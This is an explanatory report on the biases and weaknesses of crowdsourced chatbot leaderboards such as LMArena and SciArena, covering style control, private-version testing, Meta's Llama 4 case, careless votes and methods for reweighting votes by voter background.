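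Hosking and colleagues' method of combining the ratings may exaggerate this failure. Several people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the most common verdict, so if only one rater in four found a mistake, the answer counted as correct. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own judgements weren't strictly unbiased.

The raters probably didn't have much time to check each pair of answers. They received £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each. In that time they had to look for several kinds of error in both answers. The Berkeley students spent three to five minutes per battle.

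Asking raters to mark an answer's errors first also made their overall quality scores follow those errors more closely than the scores of raters who weren't asked to. An arena could therefore get different votes from the same people by asking them to check the facts before voting.

Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that the tone raised the scores. The cautious instructions produced the lowest-rated answers, but they also raised the share of refusals, which raters dislike, from 3.5% to 24%.

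All the models in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier. Today's chatbots make fewer mistakes on simple tasks, but the errors they still make may be harder for voters to spot, especially in long answers on technical subjects.

Voters on LMArena seem to reward ability overall. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary study of their votes, found that the models they liked best also tended to do well on benchmarks. This doesn't mean that voters catch errors, because a model that gets more facts right usually writes better too, and people could choose it for its writing without checking any facts.

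### Scientists judging answers about science

Specialist arenas try to recruit voters who know the subject. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific research. A visitor asks a question, for example about the difficulties of studying large RNA molecules. The site finds relevant papers and gives the same extracts to two models, which each write an answer with citations.

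The 102 researchers who voted in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and attended an hour of training. The arena later opened to the public, with a filter for suspicious voting patterns but no described test of expertise. By January 2026 it had collected 20,832 votes on 47 models.

To measure how consistent the experts were, Zhao and colleagues gave 400 comparisons to a second expert from a closely related field. They also had experts repeat some of their own comparisons at least two weeks later.

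| Field | Two experts agreed | The same expert agreed with their earlier vote |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% |
| Natural science | 82% | 94% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% |
| Humanities and social science | 78% | 96% |

People changed their minds about 6% of the time on average, while two experts disagreed 18% of the time. Most of the disagreement between experts therefore came from differences in what they knew or what they wanted from an answer, rather than from carelessness or passing moods. Experts in the humanities and social sciences were the most consistent with themselves and the least consistent with each other, as we would expect if they have stable but differing views about what makes a good answer.

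Zhao and colleagues also reviewed votes from the public. Of the 133 votes they felt able to judge, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They couldn't judge another 17 because, although they were professional researchers, they didn't know the subject well enough.

The best sign that expertise matters is how voters treated citations. Zhao and colleagues compared their results with those from Search Arena, where a general audience votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. A positive number in the table means answers with more citations of that kind tended to win.

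| Kind of citation | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Does not support the claim | +0.27 | −0.154 |

Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, perhaps because they counted the links without opening them. SciArena's voters, who were researchers, rewarded relevant citations and penalised irrelevant ones. This fits the idea that researchers read the sources, or at least know them well enough to recognise a wrong citation.

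But the two arenas differ in more than their voters. SciArena's visitors ask about research, where citations are central to the answer, and its models must all write in plain text from the same set of papers. A general audience might also pay more attention to citations under those conditions.

A ranking for a small field can be unreliable even when the raters are known to be experts. Gemini 3 Pro came first in healthcare on SciArena with 1,162 points, although it was fourth overall, 65 points behind the leader, OpenAI's o3. But it had been in only 215 battles across all four fields. If about a quarter of these were in healthcare, its win rate there has a standard error of around 7 percentage points, or nearly 50 arena points. Its lead over o3 in healthcare is only nine points, which is too small to be a reason for a hospital to choose it.

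AI judges are a poor substitute for these experts. When Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict 2,000 expert votes, the best one was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### An expert question does not need an expert voter

Arena launched its own expert ranking in November 2025. According to its help pages, the ranking uses "prompts created by expert contributors". LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this ranking with the general one for 139 models, using data from December 2025 and adjusting for length and formatting.

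| Model | General score | Expert score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 | −25 |

Grok was 5 points ahead in the general ranking, but Opus was 105 points ahead in the expert one. With those gaps, Opus would be expected to win 49% of general battles against Grok and 65% of expert ones. This pair is extreme. Models that reason at length before answering typically gained about 15 points on expert prompts, and other models typically lost about 9.

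LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. It refers to "expert users" but doesn't describe any check of their qualifications. An earlier category, introduced in LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), selected prompts by seven criteria, such as whether they were specific, required knowledge of a field or demanded technical accuracy, regardless of who the voter was.

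A difficult prompt is weak evidence that the person who submitted it is an expert. A first-year student can paste in a question from a graduate exam, be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and vote for the one that sounds more confident. A ranking based on expert-level prompts could therefore contain more undetected errors than a general one, because models are more likely to get hard questions wrong and fewer voters can tell when they do.

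The change in scores could also come entirely from the prompts. Opus may be better than Grok at hard problems, in which case any competent voter would prefer its answers. Arena could test this by showing the same answers to people with verified qualifications and to ordinary voters.

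## How large is the effect of backgrounds beside other distortions?

By current estimates, a chatbot's score in a general ranking could shift by about 9 arena points if older people were badly underrepresented among voters, and by a few points if one political side were. Rankings also shift because voters reward long answers, developers can test many versions of a chatbot and publish only the best, and some people vote carelessly. Several of these effects are better documented than the effect of backgrounds, because researchers can study them without knowing who voted.

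### How style control works

Arena's voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, estimates how much these features help a chatbot and removes that help from its score. It adds one quantity, *s*, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

*s* = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold text

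Each feature compares the two answers in a battle. For length, the software divides the difference between the answers' lengths by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The software then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable, and estimates the coefficients and the chatbots' strengths together from the votes.

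If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of battles between equally strong chatbots, an advantage of about 43 arena points. Style control would attribute this advantage to length and give both chatbots the same score. The same increase in lists adds only about 5 points, and headings and bold text add less.

LMSYS published the ranks before and after the adjustment:

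| Chatbot | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Across the 20 chatbots in the full list, the average shift was just under three places, almost the same as HUMAINE's average shift between age groups. The similarity means little, though, because LMSYS let chatbots with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank, and its list seems to cover only the top 20 after the adjustment, which would leave out any chatbot that fell below that.

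Style control now appears to be the default for ordinary chat. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there, but it described this as a temporary exception. Arena also publishes style-controlled text scores as a dataset and was still maintaining them in 2026. A staff member updated the data by hand after a user reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing.

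### Is style a distraction or part of a good answer?

Numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow, and a hard reasoning question may need a long explanation. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together for such reasons, in which case style control takes away some credit that a chatbot has earned. A randomised trial could help by showing voters the same content with and without headings, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

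However, adding bold text is easy and doesn't make an answer truer. Users can also ask a chatbot to write less or drop the bullet points, but they can't add to its knowledge by asking. These are good reasons to look at the style-controlled score when choosing a chatbot. The plain score better shows how much Arena's voters like a chatbot's answers as written.

Style control could also remove some of the differences between groups of voters. Suppose younger people like long answers much more than older people do, but the two groups agree about everything else. Their plain rankings would differ, but style control would make them roughly the same, because each group's length coefficient would account for its preference for long answers. Repeating HUMAINE's comparison with style control would show how much of the age difference comes from style.

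### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an arena score of 1,417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The arena version, which Meta had called an "experimental chat version", differed from the one people could download, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported. With style control, the arena version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle*.

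Arena then tested the version Meta had actually released. It came 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of its battles.

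The voters may well have preferred the experimental version, but its high rank was not reliable evidence about the different model that people could download. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Length and formatting explain only part of the experimental version's success, since it still ranked fifth after Arena adjusted for them. Tone may have helped too. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension of style control that counts emojis and sorts answers into five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Like style control, it relies on observed votes rather than an experiment, so it can't rule out that cheerful answers tend to be better.

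If Arena's voters are unusually young and like a chatty style, a developer who tunes a chatbot to their votes will build a chattier product for everyone.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the arena between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions that Meta had tested shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes competing chatbots, and they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few battles.

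Each score contains some random error, so a developer can raise its published score by testing many versions and publishing only the highest result. If all the versions are equally good, the highest score is expected to exceed their true score by the standard error of one score multiplied by about 1.5 for ten versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models scored between those.

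In its response, Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. A 17-point gap is unsurprising when each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits this random error. With intervals that wide, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

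Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The difference comes mostly from the larger number of votes, which reduces the random variation in scores that can be exploited.

Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests larger gains, but their paper reports the size inconsistently. The main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, while a summary gives about 100 points for ten. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers let the simulated versions vary. Also, if one of ten versions really does suit voters better, choosing it produces a more popular chatbot, and only the part of its score due to luck is an error.

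Arena defended private testing in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that if it helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". The benefit depends on whether those people's preferences resemble everyone else's.

### What Arena changed

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues thought only some developers knew they could test many versions at once. Arena replied that any developer could do so if it had the capacity, and that the rules had been public since March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models, but Arena promised in its response to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the rules hadn't made this clear.

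Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions and withdraw them.

Arena introduced a different safeguard in September 2025. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes. These votes reduce the error because the developer didn't use them to choose the model. If the score combines 3,000 votes cast before the choice with 3,000 cast after, an 11-point error falls to about 5 or 6 points.

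The rules also address the problem with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score published before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. Even with new votes and accurate labels, developers can still tune their public models to the tastes of Arena's voters.

### Unequal battles and unequal data

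Some developers' models appeared far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the smaller company Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Because Arena reweights the votes, frequent appearances mainly make a model's score more precise rather than higher.

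Frequent appearances also give developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8%, and it put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The researchers give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose developers don't release everything needed to rebuild them. Together these groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

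The researchers tested whether the data give developers an advantage by training three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
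| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering arena-style prompts without improving on general knowledge. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but converting this to about 200 points on the arena's scale would be misleading, because an AI judge chose the winners and the set of prompts was fixed, as Arena pointed out. Developers of leading chatbots also start from much stronger models, which probably have less to gain.

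Arena data may help partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Removing models can also distort a ranking if visitors' questions change. Singh and colleagues simulated four chatbots while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. When they removed one chatbot halfway through, the final order changed, because that chatbot had been judged mainly on the first kind of task. The simulation shows how an error could arise, but it doesn't measure the error on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now promises in its policy to publicly list every model it retires from battles.

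### Careless and dishonest votes

Visitors to an arena get free access to chatbots whether or not they vote thoughtfully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting could matter. They took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random choices and calculated the ranking again. Three models served as examples:

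| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

Llama-2-13b fell two places when 5% of votes were random but rose to five places above its original rank when 10% were. That looks like chance. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles, so their ranks changed easily.

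Random votes, like randomly overlooked errors, shrink the gaps between chatbots without changing their order on average. If a chatbot wins 60% of battles with sincere votes, making a tenth of all votes random cuts its lead from 70 arena points to 63. Nobody knows how many of Arena's real votes are careless, and the experiment treated all the original votes as sincere.

Dishonest votes do more damage because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. When the researchers assumed that a tenth of the votes deliberately favoured one of the test models, that model rose at least four places. Arena tries to prevent this by blocking bots and filtering out unusual votes, but the researchers argued that its protections at the time were too weak.

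Even careful raters often disagree, which makes careless votes hard to pick out. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from −12 to 27. The students had similar educations, so people with similar backgrounds can still disagree a great deal.

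### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues changed a Chatbot Arena ranking by removing two of 57,477 votes. Without them, one version of GPT-4 moved from second place to first, ahead of another version. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two chatbots, then removed the most influential votes and fitted the Bradley-Terry model again to check the result.

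In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A surprising defeat lowers a score more than an expected one, but not by much. If the GPT-4 version had been in 5,000 battles, the two defeats together would have lowered its score by about a third of a point. The two leaders must therefore have been almost exactly tied.

Wider margins are harder to overturn. When the researchers used confidence intervals to decide the ranks, they had to remove 29 votes to change which chatbots shared first place. Close contests are fragile in other fields too. In a ranking of NBA teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team came first.

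These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On all the other datasets they tested, the leader stayed first in every trial.

### Comparing the sizes

Effects measured in leaderboard places can't be converted reliably into arena points. In November 2026, the first and tenth chatbots were nine places but only 26 points apart, and the same number of points could cover more or fewer places elsewhere on the board. The number of votes needed to change a leader measures how close a contest is rather than how far any particular cause has moved it.

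Length and formatting probably affect a general ranking more than voters' age or politics do, though the estimates for voters' backgrounds are more speculative than those for style. LMSYS measured the effect of length on the arena's own votes, whereas the estimates for age and politics combine panel studies with guesses about who votes. Backgrounds could still matter about as much as lucky private tests, and either could reverse a 7-point lead. On political prompts, voters' politics could matter much more.

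More votes would help with lucky scores and near-ties, but not with an unrepresentative mix of voters or with voters' rising standards.

| Cause | Size | Evidence | Would more votes cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few older voters | About 9 arena points if people over 55 cast 10% of votes instead of 35% | Estimate based on HUMAINE | No |
| Too many voters from one political side | About 0.5 to 4 arena points from disagreement on political prompts, with a 30-point error in the mix | Estimate based on PARETO | No |
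| Longer answers | About 43 arena points for one standard deviation | Conversion of LMSYS's coefficient | No |
| Length and formatting together | Just under 3 places on average, 12 at most | Ranks of 20 chatbots before and after style control | No |
| Publishing the luckiest of many versions | About 11 arena points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes | Arena's calculation | Yes, if the votes come after the choice |
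| Entering a version tuned for voters | 2nd place instead of 32nd | Llama 4 Maverick | No |
| Training on arena data | Win rate of 49.9% instead of 23.5%, according to an AI judge | Experiment by Singh and colleagues | No |
| Random votes, 10% of the total | A 70-point lead shrinks to 63; individual models moved up to 5 places | Calculation; simulation by Zhao, Rush and Goyal | Only the random movement |
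| A near-tie for first place | 2 of 57,477 votes change the leader | Worst-case search by Huang and colleagues | Yes, unless the chatbots really are equal |

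## Can a ranking be corrected for who votes?

A platform that wants to correct for an unrepresentative mix of voters can reweight the votes it has, pay a more representative panel, publish several rankings instead of one, or count the votes under a different rule.

### Reweighting the votes

Post-stratification, which HUMAINE used, weights votes so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. In the earlier example, suppose younger people cast 800 votes and prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 60% of the time, while older people cast 200 and prefer A 40% of the time. If older people make up 60% of the target population, each of their votes should count three times (60% divided by 20%), and each younger person's vote should count as half a vote (40% divided by 80%).

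| Group | Votes | Votes for A | Weight of each vote | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 480 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Older | 200 | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | | 480 |

A's win rate falls from 56% to 48%, so B now ranks first.

Reweighting by age works only if the older people who vote have the same preferences as those who don't. The older people who vote in an arena might mostly be retired engineers. If older people as a whole prefer A 55% of the time, A's true win rate in the target population is 57%. In that case the original 56% was nearly right, and reweighting made the estimate worse by tripling the influence of older voters who were unusual for their age group.

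A platform could divide people into more groups, for example by separating engineers from everyone else, but each group would then have fewer votes. Reweighting already reduces precision somewhat, since the 1,000 weighted votes above are about as informative as 500 ordinary ones. If older people had cast only 20 of the 1,000 votes, each of their votes would have to count 30 times. The whole set would then be as informative as about 55 ordinary votes, with a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, or about 46 arena points.

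HUMAINE's age, ethnic and political groups would make 36 combinations in the US and 60 in the UK, many of them tiny. Because Petrova and colleagues added separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, they needed to know only what share of the population is over 55 and what share is Hispanic, not what share is both. But the partial pooling in their model makes a small group with unusual tastes look more like everyone else, which partly undoes the correction.

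Outsiders could reweight Arena's public votes by the language of the prompt, but not by age or politics. Khalaf and colleagues used 26,172 English votes, 4,842 Polish, 3,530 Russian and 2,565 Chinese. Polish has roughly 40 million speakers and Chinese more than a billion, so weighting all speakers equally would count each Chinese vote about 50 times as much as each Polish one. The few people who use Arena in Chinese would then strongly influence the ranking, and they may not be typical of Chinese speakers.

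### Paying a panel

A panel study can set the mix of raters before anyone votes. Its organisers can keep recruiting until every group is large enough that no vote has to count 30 times.

The main drawback is cost. HUMAINE's raters earned about £2.25 per comparison, so its 24,000 comparisons cost about £54,000 in pay. At that rate, the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text ranking would cost about £21 million.

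A panel doesn't need that many votes to be useful. In the first example above, the arena's result is wrong by 8 percentage points however many people vote, while 400 votes from a representative panel would have a standard error of 2.5 points. But if the arena were wrong by only 1 point, the panel would need about 2,500 votes on that pair to reduce its standard error to 1 point. Panels are therefore better at revealing large biases than at ranking chatbots that are nearly equal.

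Paying people also changes what they ask. Petrova and colleagues classed 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations as seeking information. Fradkin and colleagues put only 38% of English Arena prompts in that category, 19% in writing and 13% in coding. The studies used different classifiers, but the gap is large. Someone who has to think of a topic for a paid task may choose an easy question rather than bring a problem from work.

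One compromise would be to have a panel of raters with known backgrounds judge a random sample of battles from an arena. The questions would be real, but the raters would not have asked them.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, which pick their members by lottery while keeping the mix of backgrounds close to the population's. The researchers use it to select or weight the people whose preferences train a chatbot. They acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values, so a panel could match the census and still leave out important views.

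### Separate rankings for groups and prompts

A platform can give each group of voters its own ranking instead of averaging people who disagree. Moondra and colleagues looked for a small set of rankings that together fit as many Arena votes as possible. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. Their software picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

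Random votes could produce a similar result, so it does not prove that there are five groups of like-minded voters. Suppose everyone chooses between A and B by tossing a coin. One ranking gives A a 90% chance of winning, and another gives B a 90% chance. Every vote fits one of the two rankings, although nobody has a preference.

Small groups also have too few votes for a reliable ranking. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable ranking on one subject needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect up to about a million votes in total to rank chatbots on SQL.

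Frick and colleagues, who include Arena's founders, trained a language model to predict a ranking for any prompt. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but each chatbot's strength now depends on the prompt, *z*:

P(A beats B on prompt *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(z) − a(z)))

"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" replaces the part of a language model that chooses the next word with one that produces a strength score for each of 130 chatbots. The model is trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For each vote, it calculates the scores from the prompt and predicts the result from the difference between the two competitors' scores, and training then adjusts the model to make the actual vote more probable. The model can learn from votes on similar prompts, so it doesn't need thousands of votes about SQL to rank chatbots on a SQL question.

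The researchers tested this in January 2025 by entering a router in the arena. This program passed each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted strength, so maths went mostly to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing mostly to a Gemini model. The best version scored 1,389 points, compared with 1,364 for the best single chatbot it could choose, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. Part of that lead was probably luck, because this version unexpectedly beat larger ones, but every version outscored the best single chatbot.

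Prompt-to-Leaderboard can also combine its predictions for all of a person's past prompts into a "personalized" ranking. In the earlier example of programmers and retirees, who agree about answers but ask different questions, this would give each group the right order. It can't help people who ask the same question but want different answers. A conservative and a liberal who enter the same prompt about gun control get the same ranking, which mostly reflects whichever side cast more votes on similar prompts.

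### How much would a personal ranking help?

Ranking chatbots separately for each person is hard because hardly anyone votes often enough. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that only 115 of 13,383 Arena users had cast at least 25 votes. The average correlation between each of these users' rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which suggests almost no relationship, and 0.43 with Elo ratings.

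The researchers conclude that the overall ranking misleads most people, but chance could explain much of the result. These users wrote an average of 59 different prompts, and there were 20 chatbots, so a typical chatbot appeared in about six of a person's battles. Its win rate would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even someone with average tastes could get a very unusual ranking. The two correlations were calculated from the same votes, so the large gap between them comes entirely from the method.

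Because votes were scarce, Fradkin and colleagues estimated how widely tastes vary across all voters instead of ranking chatbots for individual people. They estimated that the average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but that 42% would rather not have one and 46% dislike emoji. They then collected answers from ten chatbots to 4,916 prompts, simulated users with different tastes, and calculated how often those users would prefer a personalised choice to an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best chatbot for the average user.

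| How the system chooses an answer | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Picks from ten chatbots' answers, knowing only the prompt | 54% |
| Gives each user one chatbot, knowing their tastes | 55% |
| Picks from ten chatbots' answers, knowing the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| Does the same after learning the user's tastes from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| Picks from ten Gemini answers, knowing the prompt and the user's tastes | 61% |
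| Tells Gemini what the user likes | 68% |

Knowing the user appears to matter more than knowing the prompt. Adding the user's tastes to a system that already sees the prompt and the answers provides 69% of the total gain in the study's measure of satisfaction. But that share depends on the order in which information is added, and knowing the user's tastes without seeing the answers provides only 30%.

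Much of the gain also has little to do with finding the right chatbot. Choosing from ten Gemini answers produces about two-thirds of the gain from choosing among ten different chatbots, because the same chatbot writes a different answer each time and some suit the user better, a benefit a leaderboard can't offer. Telling Gemini what the user likes worked about as well as choosing among the ten chatbots, although this result depends heavily on how much users value links.

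All these win rates are predictions, because no real user judged the personalised answers. The calculation also assumes that each person's tastes stay the same. Arena's data link only some votes by the same person, mostly from one sitting, so someone who wants a table one day and plain prose the next can look like two people with opposite tastes. If many people's preferences change like this, knowing their past choices would help less than these win rates suggest.

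The study has no data on users' backgrounds, so it can't show how much of the gain a system could get from using someone's age or country, but HUMAINE allows a rough comparison. Suppose two chatbots are tied overall, but one's win rate against the other differs by 2 to 5 percentage points between two equally large age groups, as estimated earlier. Giving each group its favourite would produce a win rate of 51% to 52.5% against the other chatbot. Giving each person the best of ten chatbots produces 55% with perfect information about their tastes, and 53% with tastes estimated from 40 comparisons.

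On these numbers, knowing a person's age gives between a fifth and a half of the benefit of knowing their tastes. This fraction is very uncertain because the two estimates come from different people and chatbots, but it fits Prolific's finding that demographics explain little of the variation in individuals' judgments. Most of that variation seems to be between people of the same background.

The value of knowing the prompt is also uncertain. When Fradkin and colleagues' system had to choose a chatbot from the prompt alone, it won only 50% of the time. Frick and colleagues' router did better under the same restriction, and real voters judged it. The router had far more training votes and a choice of 34 chatbots, and the best chatbots of early 2025 may have differed more in their strengths.

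### A voting rule that allows several winners

Other researchers keep the votes as they are but count them differently. A maximal lottery assigns each chatbot a probability instead of a score. A chatbot picked at random using these probabilities should win at least half the time on average against any rival. If one chatbot beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%.

The method is most useful when no chatbot beats all the others. Suppose A beats B in 70% of battles, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. Each chatbot then beats one rival and loses to the other.

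| Chatbot | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry score | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 1,023 | 25% |
| C | 50% | 1,000 | 50% |
| B | 45% | 977 | 25% |

The Bradley-Terry model ranks A first because of its large win over B. It predicts that A will beat C 53% of the time, but A actually wins only 40%. The lottery instead gives C the highest probability. Its guarantee can be checked against each rival. Against A, the lottery picks A a quarter of the time and ties on average, picks B a quarter of the time and wins 30% of those comparisons, and picks C half the time and wins 60%. Its overall win rate is 12.5% + 7.5% + 30% = 50%. It also wins 50% against B and C.

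Maximal lotteries are also robust to near-copies of a chatbot. Suppose C's developer releases two identical copies of it, and every pair meets equally often. All three versions of C beat A, so A's average win rate falls to 47.5%. B's rises to 52.5% because it beats all three. The Bradley-Terry order changes from A, C, B to B, C, A, although nobody's preferences have changed. In the lottery, the three versions of C share C's original 50%, and A and B keep 25% each.

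A maximal lottery still depends on who votes, because it combines the votes of all groups and extra votes from one group can change the probabilities. In February 2026, Khalaf and colleagues proposed a robust version that considers many possible mixes of groups. For each lottery, it finds the mix of voters and the rival that would produce the worst result, then chooses the lottery whose worst result is best. Researchers can allow only small changes in the mix or allow any mix, in which case the method protects whichever group the lottery serves worst.

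When the researchers split Arena votes by language, the ordinary lottery included only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. They tested both lotteries on the 20% of votes they had set aside. The robust lottery raised the win rate for the worst-served language group and slightly lowered it for the best-served one. They found the same pattern in HUMAINE votes split by raters' ethnicity.

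The test on unused votes is reassuring, because a method that looks for the worst-served group could easily react to noise. Some of the disagreements between groups are based on very few votes. For the most disputed pair on Arena, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of Claude Opus 4, the data contain 54 English battles but only 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese ones, and five votes are far too few to show what Chinese-speaking users prefer.

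### Who should the ranking represent?

Every correction for voters' backgrounds requires someone to choose a target population, and that choice can decide the winner. In the example at the start of this section, B ranks first if the target population is 60% older people. If the platform instead chooses to represent current chatbot users, and 70% of them are younger, A's win rate becomes 54% and A ranks first. Both rankings use the same 1,000 votes, and the right target population can't be determined statistically.

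A platform could let readers choose how to weight the votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people choose the kinds of prompts that matter to them and see how Arena's chatbot ranking changes. About 30% of the prompts in the data concerned software or AI, so someone who wants help with cooking or travel might prefer a different mix. Ten practitioners tried the tool, and their responses suggest that it helps people read rankings more critically. The same approach could work for voters' backgrounds if Arena recorded them. But a company could try different weights until its own chatbot came first and then advertise the result, so a platform would still need a fixed default.

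A platform could reduce the privacy risk of recording politics and ethnicity by making the questions optional and publishing only totals for large groups. However, people who refuse to state their politics may differ from those who answer, which brings back the weakness of post-stratification.

Several rankings are also less convenient than one. A company buying a chatbot for its staff usually must pick one, so a recommendation of "A 25%, B 25%, C 50%" is awkward to follow. Khalaf and colleagues suggest treating the chatbots with a positive probability as a shortlist. The buyer can then choose among them by price, and the method can also include a spending limit from the start.

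### The case for an open arena

An uncorrected arena collects blind votes on real tasks and fresh prompts at a scale that would be hard to match with a panel. At HUMAINE's rate of pay, the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues used to track voters' rising standards would have cost about £2.8 million.

Some ways of correcting a ranking require a very large number of votes. Frick and colleagues trained Prompt-to-Leaderboard on up to 1.5 million votes and their prompts, far more than any panel in this field has collected.

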